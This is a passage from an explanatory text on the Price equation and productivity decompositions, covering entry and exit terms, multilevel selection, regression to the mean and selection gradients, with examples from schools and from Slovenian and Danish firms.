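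The result also depends on whether E is really new. If E is school A under another name, in the same building and with the same teachers, then A survived and raised its score by 24 points, and all 6 points are within-unit change. No formula can settle whether E is new, so whoever links the records from the two dates has to decide.

### Slovenian factories, 1995–2000

The choice of baseline matters most when the survivors are changing quickly. Suppose all schools score 65, then one with a quarter of the pupils closes and the rest improve to 75. A new school that also scores 75 replaces the closed one. The average would have risen by 10 points without any turnover, so Melitz-Polanec assigns all 10 to the survivors. FHK assigns 2.5 to entry, because the new school scores 10 points above the old average, and Griliches-Regev assigns 1.25 to entry and 1.25 to exit.

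Melitz and Polanec call the older results biased for this reason, which is fair if the question is how the average would differ without the newcomers. FHK's 2.5 would be a reasonable measure of how much of the rise above the old standard is found in schools that did not exist before. But people often read the entry term as the amount by which newcomers raised the average, and in a growing economy it will usually overstate that amount.

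To find out how much this matters in practice, Melitz and Polanec used the accounts of Slovenian manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2000, when the economy was growing fast after market reforms. They kept firms with at least one worker, some physical capital and positive value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. This left 3,867 firms in 1995 and 4,580 in 2000. Over the period, 2,677 firms survived, 1,903 entered and 1,191 left. The entrants were small, averaging 25 workers compared with 59 for the survivors.

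Labour productivity here is the logarithm of each firm's value added per worker, and firms are weighted by employment. The table is in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small, but a rise of 50 log points is about 65%. The rows for survivors are the published percentages multiplied by the survivors' total.

| Labour productivity, 1995–2000 | Griliches-Regev | FHK | Melitz-Polanec |
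|---|---|---|---|
| Within survivors | 30.95 | 31.62 | 32.86 |
| Reallocation among survivors | 3.70 | 4.18 | 12.04 |
| Cross term | | −1.33 | |
| Entry | 4.08 | 9.90 | −2.25 |
| Exit | 11.60 | 5.96 | 7.68 |
| Total | 50.33 | 50.33 | 50.33 |

Entrants were less productive than the survivors of the same year, so they pulled the average down. The older formulas nevertheless give entry a positive contribution, because the entrants of 2000 were more productive than the average firm of 1995. Together, entry and exit account for almost 16 points under the older formulas and about 5 under Melitz-Polanec. The within-firm contribution barely differs between the methods. Most of the difference appears as reallocation among survivors, which Melitz and Polanec put at two to three times the size that the older methods give.

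From 1995 to 1996, the contribution of entry is between −2 and −3 points under all three formulas. Over longer periods, the FHK figure increases because the survivors have more time to rise above the old average, while the Melitz-Polanec figure stays slightly negative.

The finding about reallocation is less secure for total factor productivity, the output that a firm's capital and labour do not account for. Here, with firms weighted by value added, FHK reallocation is slightly negative, but the cross term is about 11 points. Counting the cross term as reallocation gives about 9 points under FHK and 8 under Melitz-Polanec, so the large difference disappears. FHK still overstates the contribution of entry, at 10.1 points against 2.6 under Melitz-Polanec.

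FHK is still widely used, and studies that use it can be hard to compare. In *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2020) cite two well-known applications in which entry and exit explain 25% of productivity growth in American manufacturing and 72% in Chinese manufacturing. They adjusted results from many countries for window length, because longer windows increase the share of growth attributed to entry and exit. In their data from Chile and South Korea, entry and exit explained under 25% of productivity growth on average when the economy grew slowly, and 37% to 58% when it grew fast.

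FHK's baseline probably does not explain this pattern by itself. In the example where every school improves equally, the newcomer has a quarter of the pupils, so the entry term is a quarter of the total however fast the schools improve. Asturias and colleagues also found the pattern with other formulas, and traced it to the productivity of entering and exiting plants rather than their size.

### The rise of American markups

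A markup is a product's price divided by its marginal cost, the cost of making one more. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated that the sales-weighted average markup of companies listed on American stock markets rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Economists and officials took a strong interest because higher markups may mean weaker competition.

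De Loecker and colleagues then split the rise with a version of FHK. They decomposed each year's change and added up the results, which keeps the cross term small because it is the product of two one-year changes. It was practically zero, and they counted it as reallocation. About two thirds of the rise came from sales moving towards firms that already had high markups, and about a third from firms raising their own. The median markup hardly changed. The split is very different when the units are whole sectors instead of firms.

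In this study, a firm enters when it first appears in the database of listed companies and exits when it delists or another firm buys it. De Loecker and colleagues give the example of two firms that merge, keep their joint share of sales and charge more. The formula records the higher markup as net entry, although from a customer's point of view the same businesses have raised their prices.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, dispute the result on more basic grounds. They found that the original code dropped every observation with a missing value for capital or for selling, general and administrative expenses. This removed 27% of the data, and the article did not mention it. Calculating markups does not require the figure for those expenses, and firms that do not report them separately tend to have lower markups,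 with the gap growing over the years.

With those firms restored, the average still reaches a similar level in 2016, but mostly because of finance and insurance. Benkard and colleagues consider that an accounting artefact, because the database counts the interest that financial firms receive as sales but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a cost. Without finance, the average rises only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35. The within-firm term becomes negative, so existing firms lowered their markups on average, while the reallocation term stays positive and outweighs it.

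According to Benkard and colleagues, the original researchers replied that outliers in the pharmaceutical industry were driving these results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry and got much the same pattern. On their evidence, the finding that sales moved towards high-markup firms looks fairly solid, but the finding that firms raised their own markups does not. The formula was the same throughout, so the change in the sign of one of its terms came from the missing firms.

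### Whether reallocation is a gain in efficiency

A positive reallocation term does not prove that resources have moved to where they do the most good. In the case of markups, customers may have moved to large firms because those firms make better products more cheaply, or the firms may have gained share because rivals found it hard to compete with them. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, used an economic model to weigh these effects. They estimated that reallocation and selection brought benefits, but that losses from high prices and overhead costs outweighed them, leaving welfare 9% lower in 2016 than in 1980. The model matches the disputed rise in markups, so this estimate is open to the same doubts.

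For labour productivity, the reallocation term weights each shift of workers by output per worker, which is an average. Whether moving a worker raises total output depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker brings. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013) therefore argue in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth* that it is wrong to read the term as the effect of reallocation on total output, a reading that is more common for labour productivity.

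They illustrate this with two plants that share 2.515 units of labour. With l units, the first plant makes 2l^0.8 and the second makes 2l^0.5, so the second runs into diminishing returns sooner. A barrier keeps 1.5 units at the first plant and 1.015 at the second. The second plant has the higher output per unit of labour, 1.99 against 1.84, but extra labour would initially add about 1.48 units of output per unit at the first plant and 0.99 at the second. When the barrier is removed, labour moves to the first plant until the two rates are equal, and total output rises from 4.78 to 4.92.

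Output per unit of labour rises by 0.05. Neither plant has become better at what it does, so the whole gain comes from moving labour. But the Baily-Hulten-Campbell and FHK formulas, with the cross term kept separate, split the gain into +0.26 within plants, −0.03 from reallocation and −0.18 from the cross term. The second plant's output per worker rose sharply because it had fewer workers, and the formulas count that as improvement within the plant.

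Two earlier surveys had applied such formulas to 25 countries, many of which had recently removed barriers to the movement of workers and capital. The reallocation term was negative in nine of the countries and the cross term in 23, so the reforms seemed to have achieved little. Nishida and colleagues examined 40 country-years of data from Chile, Colombia and Slovenia and found a negative cross term in every one. When they instead weighted the movement of labour by its estimated marginal product, reallocation contributed positively in 31 of the 40.

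Their method requires an estimate of each plant's marginal product, which depends on an assumed relation between inputs and output. The simpler formulas need no such assumption and give the correct change in the average, but their terms, like those of the Price equation, do not necessarily measure the effects of separate causes.

### Which formula to use

If no units enter or leave and the data are reliable, FHK is the most informative choice. Its within term is the change that would have occurred with shares fixed, and its reallocation term is the change that would have occurred with values fixed. It also reports the cross term separately, so readers can add it to either of the other two. Adding it to the within term gives the Price equation, which is the natural choice for comparing results with work in biology.

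Griliches-Regev is safer when errors in the data affect shares and values together. If a factory overstates its working hours, its share of hours looks too large and its output per hour too small. Foster and colleagues note that in their own formula this error produces a spurious negative cross term and inflates the within term. They add that averaging the shares over the two dates, as Griliches-Regev does, reduces the effect. They still prefer their own formula in general, because the averages mix some reallocation into the within term.

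Olley-Pakes suits data in which researchers can't link units across dates, such as two surveys of different samples of schools. It shows whether pupils are more concentrated in high-scoring schools than before, but not whether any pupils changed schools.

When units enter and leave, Melitz-Polanec is the best choice for measuring how entry and exit changed the average, particularly over several years in which the survivors changed a lot. FHK is better for comparing newcomers with the initial average. The original Baily-Hulten-Campbell entry and exit terms are hard to recommend for any purpose because their size depends on where the scale's zero is set.

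## Choosing the level at which units are counted

An apparent change within a unit may be a change in which smaller units it contains. Suppose schools A and B from case 1 are in the town's North district, C and D are in its South district, and an analyst has figures only for the districts.

| | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Score, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Learning, year 1 | Learning, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
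| North (A and B) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 55 | 56.7 | 64 | 63.3 |
| South (C and D) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 75 | 75.7 | 56 | 55.7 |

The selection term for the districts is −0.2 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 4. The town's average score rose by 5, so the analyst would attribute the remaining point to change within the districts. But no school's average score changed; North's average rose because A lost a larger share of its pupils than B, and South's rose because D grew faster than C.

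Of the 7 points by which the gap widened, 1.4 appear as change within districts, even though every school taught exactly as before. Because test scores rose while learning fell in both districts, the analyst might well suspect, wrongly, that teachers had started drilling pupils for the test.

The same thing can happen inside a school. Suppose a school has four pupils, who score 60, 80, 90 and 90, and the first one leaves. The school's average rises from 80 to 86.7, although no pupil has learned anything. This is a within-unit change of 6.7 points if schools are the units, but it is all selection if pupils are the units, because the pupil who left has a relative fitness of 0 and the others have 4/3 each. The arithmetic is the same if the school forced the pupil out.

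Moving down a level can also turn selection into within-unit change. In case 1, parents' choice of schools counts as selection when schools are the units. But if the same children sat the test in both years, each child has the same weight in both averages, so with children as units the selection term is 0. The whole rise of 5 is then within-unit change, since the children who switched schools must have scored higher afterwards.

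### The two-level equation

To separate the levels, let Q be a district's share of the town's pupils, Z its average score, and s a school's share of the pupils in its district. A school's share of the whole town is then q = Qs. With districts as units, the Price equation is

Δz̄ = Σ (ΔQ)Z + Σ Q′(ΔZ)

Each ΔZ is the change in a district's average, so we can split it in the same way, now summing over the schools in that district:

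ΔZ = Σ (Δs)z + Σ s′(Δz)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

Δz̄ = Σ (ΔQ)Z + Σ Q′[Σ (Δs)z] + Σ Q′[Σ s′(Δz)]

The three terms are selection between districts, selection between schools within districts, and change within schools. Because Q′s′ = q′, the last term equals Σ q′(Δz), the within-unit term we would get if we ignored districts. Adding districts above the schools therefore splits the selection term in two but doesn't change the within-school term.

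In case 1, A's share of North's pupils falls from a half to a third, which raises North's average by 1.67. Multiplying this by North's later share of 0.3 gives 0.5. The same calculation for South also gives 0.5, so selection between schools within districts contributes 1 point.

| Case 1 | Between districts | Between schools inside districts | Within schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +4 | +1 | 0 | +5 |
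| Learning | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −2 |
| Gap | +5.6 | +1.4 | 0 | +7 |

We can repeat the step for classes within schools or pupils within classes. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) presents the expansion in almost this notation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the covariance form instead. When we multiply that form by mean fitness, the left side becomes W̄Δz̄, and the second term on the right becomes an average of the same product across groups. We can therefore substitute the equation into itself once for each level.

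The substitution works only if every smaller unit belongs to one larger unit throughout. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* meets this condition by defining a group's later share as the part of the later population that came from the group's members, wherever that part is now. If an analyst instead counts a school that moves from North to South as leaving one district and entering the other, the analysis needs entry and exit terms within the districts.

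The two selection terms can have opposite signs, in which case a single selection term would show only the net result. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* describes a computer simulation of altruism in which selection inside colonies tended to work against altruists, so altruism could persist only if colonies with more altruists did better than the others.

The equation works for any grouping, however arbitrary. If the town had put A and D in one district and B and C in the other, both districts would have begun with an average of 65 and kept half the pupils. All 5 points of selection would then be within districts. Frank writes in his article on selection and transmission that the theory works for practically any conception of a group, but that most possible groups have no biological meaning.

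### Danish firms, 1992–2010

Economists often find that the movement of workers between firms contributes little to productivity growth. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, suspected that this was partly because the analyses left out a level. He used data on Danish firms to compare a decomposition of productivity growth that ignored industries with one that grouped firms by industry.

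Holm measured labour productivity as value added per full-time worker and weighted firms by employment. He analysed 1992–1999 and 2000–2010 separately because Statistics Denmark switched in 2000 to a database that calculated value added differently. He left out firms with fewer than eight full-time workers because their figures included the most extreme outliers. A firm therefore counts as entering when it hires its eighth full-time worker, which makes the entry and exit terms harder to interpret. The remaining firms had over 90% of private-sector employment in the first period and about 80% in the second.

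For the single-level split, he used the FHK formula and counted the cross term as change within firms. For the two-level split, he added a term for selection between industries and compared each firm with the average of its own industry instead of the national average. The table gives each term's contribution to growth in percentage points.

| Period and total growth | Levels | Between industries | Between firms | Within firms | Entry | Exit |
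|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999, 3.42% | One | | 1.81 | −0.22 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | Two | −0.76 | 2.19 | −0.22 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| 1993–1997, 0.81% | One | | 0.23 | −0.09 | −1.83 | 2.49 |
| | Two | −1.98 | 1.88 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2003–2007, 9.86% | One | | 1.82 | 8.14 | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| | Two | −2.36 | 1.99 | 8.14 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| 2000–2010, 22.61% | One | | 8.11 | 6.89 | 5.21 | 2.41 |
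| | Two | 3.34 | 4.86 | 6.89 | 6.28 | 1.23 |

The contribution from within firms is necessarily the same under both methods. Adding industries as a level raises selection between firms most in 1993–1997, from 0.23 to 1.88. Selection between industries worked in the opposite direction in that period, so the two nearly cancelled in the single-level figures.

This happened because Danish workers were moving from manufacturing into services. Many service industries need a lot of labour, so their value added per worker is low. Suppose value added per worker averages 100 nationally and 60 in retail, and a shop at 80 takes on more staff. The single-level formula compares the shop with 100 and counts its growth as a loss. The two-level formula compares it with 60 and counts its growth as a gain from selection between shops. If retail as a whole is growing, the two-level formula also records a loss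 from selection between industries. Entry looks worse in the single-level figures in every period for the same reason.

For 2000–2010 the bias goes the other way. Highly productive industries such as pharmaceuticals grew while less productive ones such as furniture making shrank, and the single-level split counted these gains as selection between firms. Holm writes in his abstract that the traditional method is biased downwards, but he concludes more carefully that the direction of the bias depends on how the economy is changing.

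The choice of industry classification also affects the result. Holm tried industry codes with two, three and four digits and found stronger selection between firms when industries were defined more narrowly. He had expected this, because firms in a narrow industry need similar workers and are more likely to compete for them. The published figures use the four-digit codes, which gave 300 industries in the first period and 361 in the second.

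The selection term can be large even when productivity barely predicts which firms will grow. In the single-level split for Danish firms, selection between firms accounted for 83% of productivity growth between 2007 and 2010, yet the correlation between a firm's productivity in 2007 and its later growth was only 0.03. Productivity varied so much between firms that even a weak tendency for the more productive ones to grow was enough to raise the average.

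### The length of the interval

Holm also varied the time between measurements, comparing a single eight-year step for 2000–2008 with the sum of several shorter steps. Productivity grew by 16.8% in total however he divided the period.

| 2000–2008 | Between industries | Between firms | Within firms | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 years | 1.06 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.92 | 1.17 |
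| Two steps of 4 years | −0.05 | 8.46 | 3.21 | 1.92 | 3.25 |
| Four steps of 2 years | 0.59 | 9.22 | 2.46 | 0.51 | 4.02 |
| Eight steps of 1 year | 0.17 | 17.19 | −3.67 | −1.07 | 4.18 |

With yearly steps, selection between firms is more than three times as large as with a single step, and the within-firm contribution changes from positive to negative. A reader who saw only the first row would think that firms had improved, while one who saw only the last would think that they had got worse and that selection had more than offset the decline.

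Suppose two schools each have half the pupils and score 60. In the first year, one of them improves to 80. In the second year, its share of pupils rises to 0.8, which brings the overall average to 76. Measured over the full two years, selection is 0 because the schools had the same starting score, and all 16 points are within-unit change. Measured year by year, 10 points are within-unit change in the first year and 6 are selection in the second. The yearly split is better here because parents were responding to the new score.

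This is essentially Holm's explanation. The selection term uses starting values, and a firm's productivity in 2000 does little to explain why workers joined it in 2007. The entry term shrinks with shorter steps because new firms tend to be less productive than their industry at first, and over an eight-year step many of the weakest open and close between the two measurements.

The yearly figures, however, are sensitive to errors in firms' records. If a firm's records understate its workforce in one year and are right the next, its share seems to grow and its productivity to fall, which adds to selection and subtracts from within-firm change. With yearly steps, this error can enter the sum eight times. Some of the 17.19 may come from such errors, although Holm's figures do not show how much. Selection also does not always grow as the steps get shorter. For 1992–1998 it was 3.59 points in a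 single step, 9.80 in two-year steps and 7.15 in one-year steps.

Holm leaves open which interval is best. A sensible starting point is the time between one round of choices and the next, such as a year for schools that admit pupils every autumn. When the data allow, repeating the split with longer intervals shows how much the result depends on interval length. Comparing studies that used different intervals is risky, and Holm doubts that anyone should do it.

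### Finding the right level

The choice of units depends first on where shares are allocated. In the town, parents choose schools, so schools are the natural units. If a ministry moved money between districts and parents had no choice of school, districts would be better. The same test helps decide what a share should measure. Holm used employment rather than sales, partly because firms sell in many markets at once and compete with imports, which makes it nearly impossible to tell which firms compete for the same customers.

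The value also has to persist at that level long enough to affect the next allocation. If a class's average score varies randomly from year to year, parents who choose last year's best class are choosing an advantage that won't last, even if the school as a whole is reliably good. The biologist George Williams similarly defined a gene as hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information itself changes.

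Frank shows that the ratio in Williams's comparison changes as selection proceeds, which makes the comparison harder to use. Suppose a harmful gene variant reduces its carriers' success by 10%, and one normal copy in 10,000 mutates into it each generation. When half of all copies are harmful, selection removes them 500 times as fast as mutation adds them. When one copy in a thousand is harmful, the two rates are equal. Selection against the variant is still just as severe, but it has fewer copies to remove. For schools or firms, it is therefore better to check persistence directly, by seeing whether units with high values on one date usually still have them on the next.

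Finally, selection can be measured only if someone recorded the starting values of the units that were later discarded. Suppose the school with four pupils deletes the records of anyone who leaves. The remaining files show scores of 80, 90 and 90 in both years, so an analyst would find no change and would not know that the average had once been 80.

It is usually best to count units at the lowest level that passes all three tests. Sometimes there are no records of the units discarded at the level where shares are allocated. For example, a school may select its pupils but publish only its average. The analyst then has to use schools as units and should describe the within-unit term as change within schools, including changes in who attends them. Calling it improvement would claim more than the data can support.

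### When several levels qualify

If more than one level passes, the two-level equation can include them all. Holm recommends running the single-level split as well, because he noticed some effects of structural change only by comparing the two. But a large term at one level does not prove that anyone was choosing at that level. In case 1, the between-district term accounts for 4 of the 5 points, even though parents looked only at schools' scores. South gained pupils only because the high-scoring schools were there.

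Biologists often use *contextual analysis* to check for this. They fit a regression that predicts each member's fitness from its own value and its group's average, and attribute to the group only what the member's own value cannot explain. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* applies this method to male aggression in mating, using each male's own aggression and the average in his pool. The method can cover more levels. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* notes that the lowest level in the regression must be the level at which the researcher is studying fitness differences.

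The table shows the results of both methods for the four schools under three assumptions about how parents choose. The regression columns give the increase in relative fitness associated with one more point of score.

| What attracts pupils | Selection between districts | Selection between schools inside districts | Regression: school's score | Regression: district's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
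| The school's score (case 1) | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The district's average | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The school's lead over its district's average | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The district term is 4 in the first two rows, and only the regression shows whether parents cared about the district. In the third row, each district keeps exactly half the pupils, and families compare schools only with others nearby. The Price equation correctly shows no shift between districts, but the regression gives the district's average a negative effect because a school with a given score attracts fewer pupils when its neighbours are better. This effect on the school is real, but it doesn't mean that low-scoring districts were gaining pupils.

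Neither method can therefore replace knowledge of how the choices were made. Martins and Nomura (2026) reach a similar view in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group selection. They argue that much of the long dispute over group selection continues because researchers are answering different questions, and that an algebraic split gives information about causes only when its terms match the process that produced the data.

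They also distinguish between groups as settings in which members do well or badly and groups as units that themselves survive, multiply or disappear. This distinction affects which average to explain. In case 1, the score of the average pupil's school rose from 65 to 70, but the score of the average district, counting North and South equally, rose only from 65 to 66.2. The first figure matters to a town that cares about its pupils. The second would matter to a government that kept or abolished whole districts. Similarly, AI developers may reward single outputs of a model or keep and discard entire models.

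## Checking for noise and confounding

So far, the town's schools have had exact scores, and parents have usually caused the changes in each school's share of pupils. Real scores contain luck, and pupils move for many reasons. The two terms of the Price equation still sum to the total change, but luck can make the within-unit term nonzero when no school has changed, and the selection term for scores can be large even when nobody looks at scores.

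### Regression to the mean

Write a school's published score as z = t + e, where t is what the school would average over many sittings of the test and e is that year's luck. If t stays the same, the next score is z′ = t + e′ and the change is Δz = e′ − e. Luck averages zero and is unrelated to t or to luck in the other year. Parents see only the published score, and shares respond to it in a straight line:

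w = 1 + b(z − z̄)

The selection term, S, is then Cov(w, z) = b Var(z), and the within-unit term is

E(wΔz) = E(we′) − E(we)

E(we′) is zero on average, because parents choose before the second year's luck occurs. But w does depend on the first year's luck, which makes E(we) equal to b Var(e). The *reliability* of the scores, r, is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences between schools, Var(t)/Var(z). Luck accounts for the rest, so Var(e) = (1 − r)Var(z), and therefore

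E(wΔz) = −b(1 − r)Var(z) = −(1 − r)S

In case 1, S was 5. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8, we should expect a within-unit term of −0.2 × 5 = −1, although no school has got worse. The table shows how this −1 arises, assuming that each school's next score moves a fifth of the way back to the average of 65.

| | Score, year 1 | Expected score, year 2 | Share, year 2 | Later share × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
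| A | 50 | 53 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| B | 60 | 61 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| C | 70 | 69 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 80 | 77 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Town average or sum | 65 | 69 | | −1.0 |

D's 80 probably included some good luck, and A's 50 some bad luck. Statisticians call the drift back toward the average *regression to the mean*. The four changes cancel out if we weight the schools equally, but D's loss has four times the weight of A's gain because pupils moved to D. An analyst who saw the −1 might blame overcrowding at the popular schools, or teachers who had stopped trying.

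Animal breeders use much the same arithmetic to predict the response to selection. They multiply the selection differential, their name for Cov(w, z), by heritability, which is the slope of offspring values on parental values. Okasha and Otsuka derive this rule from the Price equation by assuming that values do not change on average and that nothing other than z links a unit's fitness to its later value. For the schools, the slope of later scores on earlier ones is r, so the total change should be rS, or 4.

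That second assumption can easily fail. If families judge schools by what they know first-hand, and the published score is only a noisy record of it, shares respond to t but not to e. The expected within-unit term is then zero, and S needs no correction. So we have to know what people saw when they chose. The assumption of a straight-line response matters less. If t and e are normally distributed, the formula also holds when, for example, families abandon every school below some cut-off.

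Noise can also create a proxy gap. Suppose learning at each school equals t exactly, so the gap between score and learning is pure luck and averages zero. Selection on the published score adds 1 point to the average gap, and regression to the mean removes it when the schools are next tested. But an auditor who compares new learning data with the old scores of the schools that families chose will still find a 1-point gap, because families chose schools partly for lucky scores.

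### Removing the noise

The best correction is to use a second measurement from the starting date that didn't influence anyone's choice. For example, the schools could sit another test in the same term and leave the results unpublished. Its errors are unrelated to w, so using it as the starting value gives an expected selection term of 4 and an expected within-unit term of 0. Holding out part of the data works the same way. The town could publish scores based on the odd-numbered questions and use the even-numbered ones to calculate the two terms. A shorter test has larger errors, but they don't bias either term as long as they are independent of the errors in the published scores. The errors in two halves of one test won't be independent if half of a school's pupils had flu that morning, so it is better to hold the second test on a different day.

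If nobody took a second measurement at the start, the later scores can partly replace it. We can rewrite the Price equation as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

where the last term is the average change weighted by the *earlier* shares. In the table above, this gives 4 and 0. It has a cost, however, because the first term now also includes any real improvement at schools that grew. In case 3, where C and D improved while gaining pupils, it gives 6 and 2 instead of 5 and 3.

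The rewritten form also requires a later score for every school that closed. Price treated such units as unchanged. Okasha and Otsuka argue that for causal questions the right figure is the change the unit would have shown if it had survived, which nobody can observe. If A closed in the noisy example, treating it as unchanged would replace its expected gain of 3 with 0 and lower E(Δz) from 0 to −0.75.

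A third option is to estimate r and move (1 − r)S from the selection term to the within-unit term. The estimate has to come from the units in question. A test publisher's figure for individual pupils doesn't apply to school averages, and a figure from one town may not apply in another. With S = 5 and r = 0.8, the variance of 125 consists of 100 from real differences and 25 from luck. In a town where real differences between schools contribute a variance of only 25, the same amount of luck would reduce r to 0.5, and half of any selection term would be noise.

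### Chance when units are few

Shares also change by chance, and in a small population chance alone can produce a covariance. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, gives an example with a population of two, one of which carries a gene. The carrier has two offspring and the other has none, so the gene's frequency rises from a half to 1. The covariance is 0.5, which accounts for the whole change, and the slope of fitness on the gene is 2. But if a coin toss had determined the parent of each offspring, the carrier would have produced both a quarter of the time.

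Four schools are not much better. Suppose parents ignore the scores, and the relative fitnesses of case 1 (0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6) fall on the schools at random. Of the 24 possible arrangements, one gives a selection term of 5 and three give 4, so chance produces a term of at least 4 one time in six. With n units of equal size, the standard deviation of the selection term under chance is the standard deviation of w times that of z, divided by √(n − 1). This is 2.9 points for these four schools and would be 0.5 for 101 schools that varied as much. When the units differ in size, shuffling the relative fitnesses among units of similar size gives a rough idea of how large a selection term chance can produce.

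Van Veelen, an economist, thinks people overlook this problem because opinion polls have shaped their intuitions. In a poll, the uncertainty disappears once we have asked everybody. He imagines records of every British child born between 2000 and 2005 with a certain genetic disorder. If one child in a thousand has it, there will be a few thousand cases, and a doctor can use them to estimate a new patient's chance of reaching adulthood. If only one in a million has it, there may be fewer than five cases, and the doctor will still know little even though the records are complete.

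Complete records show, without sampling error, how much the town's average rose because pupils changed schools. But the four schools give only a small sample of the choices parents might have made, so sampling error matters when asking whether parents respond to scores. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on life's origins and evolution, also warns that chance alone can inflate the covariance.

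Randomness may not average out even across many units. In the working paper *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, Farzulla (2026) lists common shocks, clustered networks and a few dominant units as reasons. For example, if one new bus route brings pupils to 50 schools, the schools' gains are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

Chance affects the within-unit term too. The expected −1 in the noisy example is an average over many towns. With normally distributed luck, the term in a single town of four schools would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so it would often be positive. With 400 such schools, the standard deviation would be about 0.37, and the −1 would be visible.

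### Changes in the measuring instrument

If next year's test is easier and adds 3 points to every school's score, every Δz rises by 3 and so does the within-unit term. The selection term stays the same because it uses only starting values. If the auditors' exam has not changed, the proxy gap also widens by 3 points, and an analyst who trusts the label "within-unit" may look for the cause in the schools rather than in the test.

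An easier test may not help every school equally. If a new section suits only D's syllabus and raises D's score by 6 points, the within-unit term rises by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. The effect of the new test therefore depends partly on how many pupils have moved to D.

To correct for a change in the test, examiners can give both versions to the same pupils in the same week, or carry some questions over from one year to the next, and then subtract the difference at each school. If neither is possible, it is better to break the series, as Holm did with his Danish data when Statistics Denmark changed how it calculated value added.

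### The housing case

Now suppose the scores are exact and the schools do not change, but a developer builds a large housing estate in the South district while North loses homes. Families send their children to whichever nearby school has room, without looking at scores. North's share of the pupils falls to 0.3 and South's rises to 0.7, with each district's pupils still split evenly between its two schools.

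| | Score | Audited learning | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Relative fitness w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (North) | 50 | 66 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| B (North) | 60 | 62 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| C (South) | 70 | 58 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| D (South) | 80 | 54 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The selection term for scores is −5 − 6 + 7 + 8 = 4. For learning it is −1.6, so the proxy gap widens by 5.6. These figures look like a milder version of case 1. The correlation between score and relative fitness is 0.89.

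A *hitchhiker trait* spreads because it is correlated with what is selected, as a language model's habits can during training. The score is a hitchhiker trait here because it was correlated with room for new houses. Publishing audited learning instead of scores would therefore have no effect here, although it could have slowed the growth of the gap in case 1.

Comparing schools in the same district shows the difference. In case 1, A lost ground to B, and C lost ground to D. In the housing case, the schools in each district grew or shrank at the same rate. A regression does this comparison for all the schools at once. Let d be 1 for schools in South and 0 for schools in North. Regressing w on score alone gives a slope of 0.032 per point, but regressing it on both score and district gives

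w = 0.6 + 0 × score + 0.8 × d

This fits all four schools exactly, and the score's coefficient is 0.

### Selection gradients

Biologists call a coefficient of this kind a *selection gradient*: the slope of relative fitness on one trait when the other measured traits are held constant. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced the method in 1983 to measure selection on traits that are correlated with one another. It separates direct selection on a trait from the indirect effects of selection on its correlates. For scores in the town,

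selection term = (score's gradient) × Var(z) + (district's gradient) × Cov(z, d)

The variance of the scores is 125 and their covariance with d is 5.

| | Score's gradient | District's gradient | Direct selection on score | Indirect, through district | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Housing case | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) applied the method to firms in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*. Firms compete for workers and capital as well as customers, and each market may favour different characteristics. For example, firms with low wage costs may grow faster, and so may firms that can easily adapt their workforce. But if adaptable firms also tend to have high wage costs, because staff turnover requires retraining, the averages of both characteristics may stay the same even though both affect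 growth.

To test the method, Holm and colleagues simulated populations of 100 firms with three characteristics. By design, firms grew faster if they had less of the first and more of the second and third. When the characteristics were uncorrelated, the averages moved as expected, and the average of the first fell by 0.376 in a typical run. The researchers then increased the correlation between the first two. In one run with a correlation of 0.95, the average of the first characteristic rose by 0.079, although its gradient was −0.513.

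Multiplying out the figures for that run shows why. Direct selection lowered the average by 0.531, and selection on the second characteristic, which was strongly correlated with the first, raised it by 0.496. That left a small fall, which the third characteristic turned into a rise by adding 0.115. The simulation had made the third characteristic independent of the first, but the two happened to be correlated in this sample of 100.

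For real data, they advise weighting the regression by starting shares, including an intercept, and using the population covariance. The direct and indirect parts then add up exactly to the selection term whichever traits the analyst includes, so an exact sum is not evidence that the list of traits is complete. An analyst who didn't record the district would get a gradient of 0.032 for score, and the parts would still sum to 4.

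A regression also cannot separate traits that always go together. Score and audited learning lie on a straight line in these four schools, so no regression could show whether parents in case 1 liked high scores or low learning. If parents respond to real quality and the score is a noisy measure of it, the score's gradient will be too small, and the regression will attribute part of the effect to the district because it also indicates quality.

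### The dispute over causes

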